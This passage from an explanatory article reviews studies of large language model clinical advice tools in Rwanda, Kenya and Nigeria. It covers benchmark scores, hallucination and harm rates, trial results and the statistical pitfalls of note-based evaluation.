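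General models handled Kinyarwanda well in another part of the project. The team first translated the questions into English with a specialised Rwandan tool, and linguists left only 586 of its 2,784 translations unchanged. After the team switched to GPT-4o, the linguists left 2,711 of about 2,825 unchanged. The Kinyarwanda replies used 30% more tokens than the English ones, so they were slightly more expensive.

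The Rwandan questions were much tidier than a clinic's notes. The health workers had learned a standard format for describing a case, the nurses had removed incomplete questions, and the linguists had corrected the transcripts. The test therefore covers local illnesses and practice fairly well, but it includes little of the difficulty of local wording.

### Scenarios from Kenyan nurses

The Kenyan benchmark began with 7,606 scenarios written by 145 nurses in three counties. Fifty-one doctors wrote replies by hand, as if advising a nurse. After quality checks, 5,107 scenarios remained. Mwaniki and colleagues drew 507 of these, up to 46 from each of 12 areas of nursing, for six Kenyan family physicians to score. Neonatal care therefore counts as much as adult health, regardless of how much of a clinic's work each makes up.

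The five models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, all from 2025. The prompt told each one that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and should draw on local guidelines where appropriate, but it included no guideline text. The models had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining. These are mean scores out of 5, with higher always better:

| Criterion | Clinicians | Models |
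|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Including critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limited extent of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Fit with local culture and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Avoiding unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The models' scores for guidelines suggest that concept shift was modest for these questions, perhaps partly because Kenyan practice overlaps with international guidance. Penda's prompt, for instance, gives the World Health Organization's rehydration volumes for children. A model trained on international guidance has already learned much of what a Kenyan nurse should do, and needs local instruction mainly where Kenyan practice differs.

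The doctors did relatively well on fit with local culture and resources, trailing the best model by about half a point, compared with almost two points on guidelines. Their low scores on other criteria partly reflect the study's design. They assumed that the nurse knew the basics and wrote a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Most of the doctors had also been in practice for less than a year. Mwaniki and colleagues caution that a short answer may be a sensible adaptation to limited drugs, money and time, and that the scores don't show that the models would provide better care.

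The evaluators also often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the criterion and the source of the answer. All the questions were in English, the language of clinical records and training in Kenya, so the study doesn't cover patients' own accounts in Swahili or a mixture of languages.

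### Real notes without local guidelines

The first version of AI Consult let clinicians press a button during a visit to get several paragraphs of advice from GPT-4o, based on unedited notes. The model had no fine-tuning, retrieval or added Kenyan guidelines, so this version comes closest to a test of an unadapted model in a clinic. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits between July and September 2024.

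The physicians judged that 99% of the responses wholly or mostly followed local guidelines. They found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%), counting misreadings as well as invented facts. Fourteen of these involved drug names or abbreviations. In one, GPT-4o expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In eight others, it misinterpreted a measurement, such as treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal when it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A line in the prompt could prevent both mistakes.

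Potentially harmful recommendations were more common (115, or 7.8%). The physicians considered 37 of them major concerns, and one reviewer contributed 10 of those. Agweyu and colleagues write that when the advice was inappropriate, it was often because it didn't suit Kenyan primary care, for example by suggesting tests or drugs that the clinics lacked. This is hard to confirm from the physicians' labels. The physicians marked only three of the 115 as culturally or contextually inappropriate, but they may have labelled recommendations for unavailable drugs as "inappropriate medication", the largest group, with 54.

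Harmful advice also seemed more likely than good advice to affect the record. It appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), while the researchers counted clinicians as acting on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 58% probably overstates how readily clinicians followed bad suggestions. An audit of the major concerns found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then left the note unchanged would count as having adopted harmful advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm.

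### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda's second version, with the localised prompts, runs automatically as the clinician fills in the record. It shows green when GPT-4o finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits, with 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rating a random sample of 5,666. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool. These are the results for the main period, from March onwards:

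| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The two columns together imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, neither statistically significant. Penda then coached its clinicians and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. It had also been revising the prompts and speeding up the software. Any of these changes could explain the larger effect that followed, but it shows that good advice isn't enough if clinicians don't use it.

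In response to feedback from clinicians, Penda revised the prompt to stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't do and details that they didn't routinely record. Negative ratings fell from about 13% of all ratings in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. This is some evidence that the revision helped, though the clinicians may also have become used to the tool, and they rated only an eighth of its responses. In a survey at the end, some clinicians still wanted more local context. One asked for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency, and another wanted the tool to include locally available drugs.

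The raters worked only from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Some clinicians may therefore have improved their notes more than their care. Two raters judging the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Patients' reports showed no clear difference between the groups. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

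### The randomised trial at Penda

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patient outcomes as its main measure. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. The trial counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

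Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These counts give a raw odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjustment for the clinical officer and the clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favour of the tool.

An adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics, as in this invented example:

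| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 failures in 800 patients (3%) | 8 in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 8 in 800 (1%) |
| Both | 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 in 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. The trial's two groups were also spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. When the groups were compared within each clinic, the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics.

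The adjusted result is still compatible with no benefit. The best estimate is that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 prevented to one caused. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to confirm a modest improvement.

The trial also replicated the earlier finding on notes. Six Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. But the groups did not differ detectably in correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition in children. These are areas where a localised prompt should help clinicians follow national guidance. Some of the estimates were imprecise because the numbers were small.

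The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The difference between this rate and the 7.8% of harmful responses from the first version shouldn't be credited to localisation, because the later figure covers only alerts that GPT-4o itself classified as serious, and the physicians used a different scale. The localised version cost more to run because it had longer prompts and called the model several times per visit. It cost about 4 US cents per patient, compared with half a cent for a single request to the first version. Antibiotic spending fell by 15 cents per patient, which was more than the localised version cost to run.

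### On-site physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria

Reviews based on clinical notes are limited because notes can omit or misstate what happened during a visit. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, drafted a plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The team had developed the model's prompt through extensive piloting, partly to keep its comments short and discourage unnecessary laboratory tests.

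The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The share of plans missing a medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while the share missing a diagnosis stayed at 43%.

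The researchers also tested patients with relevant symptoms for three conditions, which shows whether the model's advice matched the illnesses actually present:

| Share of patients | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had symptoms and a positive test | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Health worker ordered a test, before advice | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Health worker ordered a test, after advice | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
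| Physician ordered a test | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Positive but not tested, before advice | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Positive but not tested, after advice | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |

The model reduced malaria testing a little, which suits clinics where few patients had the disease. Health workers still ordered more than twice as many malaria tests as the physicians. For anaemia, the advice led to about five more tests per 100 patients, but almost none of the extra tests were for people with anaemia. The physicians missed about as many cases of anaemia and urinary infection as the health workers did, so agreement with a physician does not prove that a plan is correct.

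The clearest reason for caution about reviews of notes comes from 59 patients whose plans academic physicians also rated. Abaluck and colleagues chose mainly cases with serious errors or large changes between the plans. Judging from the notes, the academics found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found errors only 4 points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. The academics had more training and may have recognised future risks that the on-site physicians missed, especially from high blood pressure. Or the on-site physicians may have known which treatments their patients were likely to keep up. In either case, the improvement in Penda's notes might have looked smaller to doctors who had met the patients.

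The results may have been weak because the health workers failed to ask about important symptoms, which were then missing from the model's input. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. This improved its advice but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Local practice may explain some of the rest. The clinics train their staff in their own protocols, which include rules against overusing antimalarials and antibiotics. Running the same cases with and without those protocols in the prompt would show how much they matter.

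The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that would bring their plan closer to the physician's.

### Comparing local context with fine-tuning

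None of these clinic studies compared a general model with one fine-tuned on the same clinic's records. The control groups were clinicians working without AI, or the same clinicians before they saw the advice. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of several factors, including the model, the prompt, the software and the staff's willingness to use it. A fine-tuned model might have done better in Kano, or it might have learned to order malaria tests for half of the patients, as the health workers did.

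The evidence weakens the claim that a model always needs local tuning. GPT-4o gave mostly guideline-consistent advice on Kenyan clinicians' real notes before Penda had added any guidelines. This is consistent with GPT-3.5's result on Pakistani hospital notes and with the Japanese outpatient study, where fine-tuning added little to a large model that already had local examples in its prompt. But the Japanese models only had to extract facts from notes, so the small gain from fine-tuning doesn't predict how much it would improve treatment advice.

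Good performance in one place also doesn't measure distribution shift. If reviewers find harmful advice in 7.8% of visits in Nairobi, the shift could account for all of it or none, depending on how often the same model gives harmful advice on comparable notes from places its training data covers well. Nobody had the same physicians review American or British notes using the same scale.

Penda already has the means to run the missing comparison between general and fine-tuned models. Korom and colleagues report that during Penda's 2025 study, AI Consult also ran in a "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, analysing their notes and storing its responses without showing them. A clinic could use the same arrangement to run a general model and a fine-tuned one on every visit, each with and without the local guidelines. Physicians who had seen the patients could then judge a random sample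 of the visits on which the versions disagreed, before any of the advice reached a clinician.
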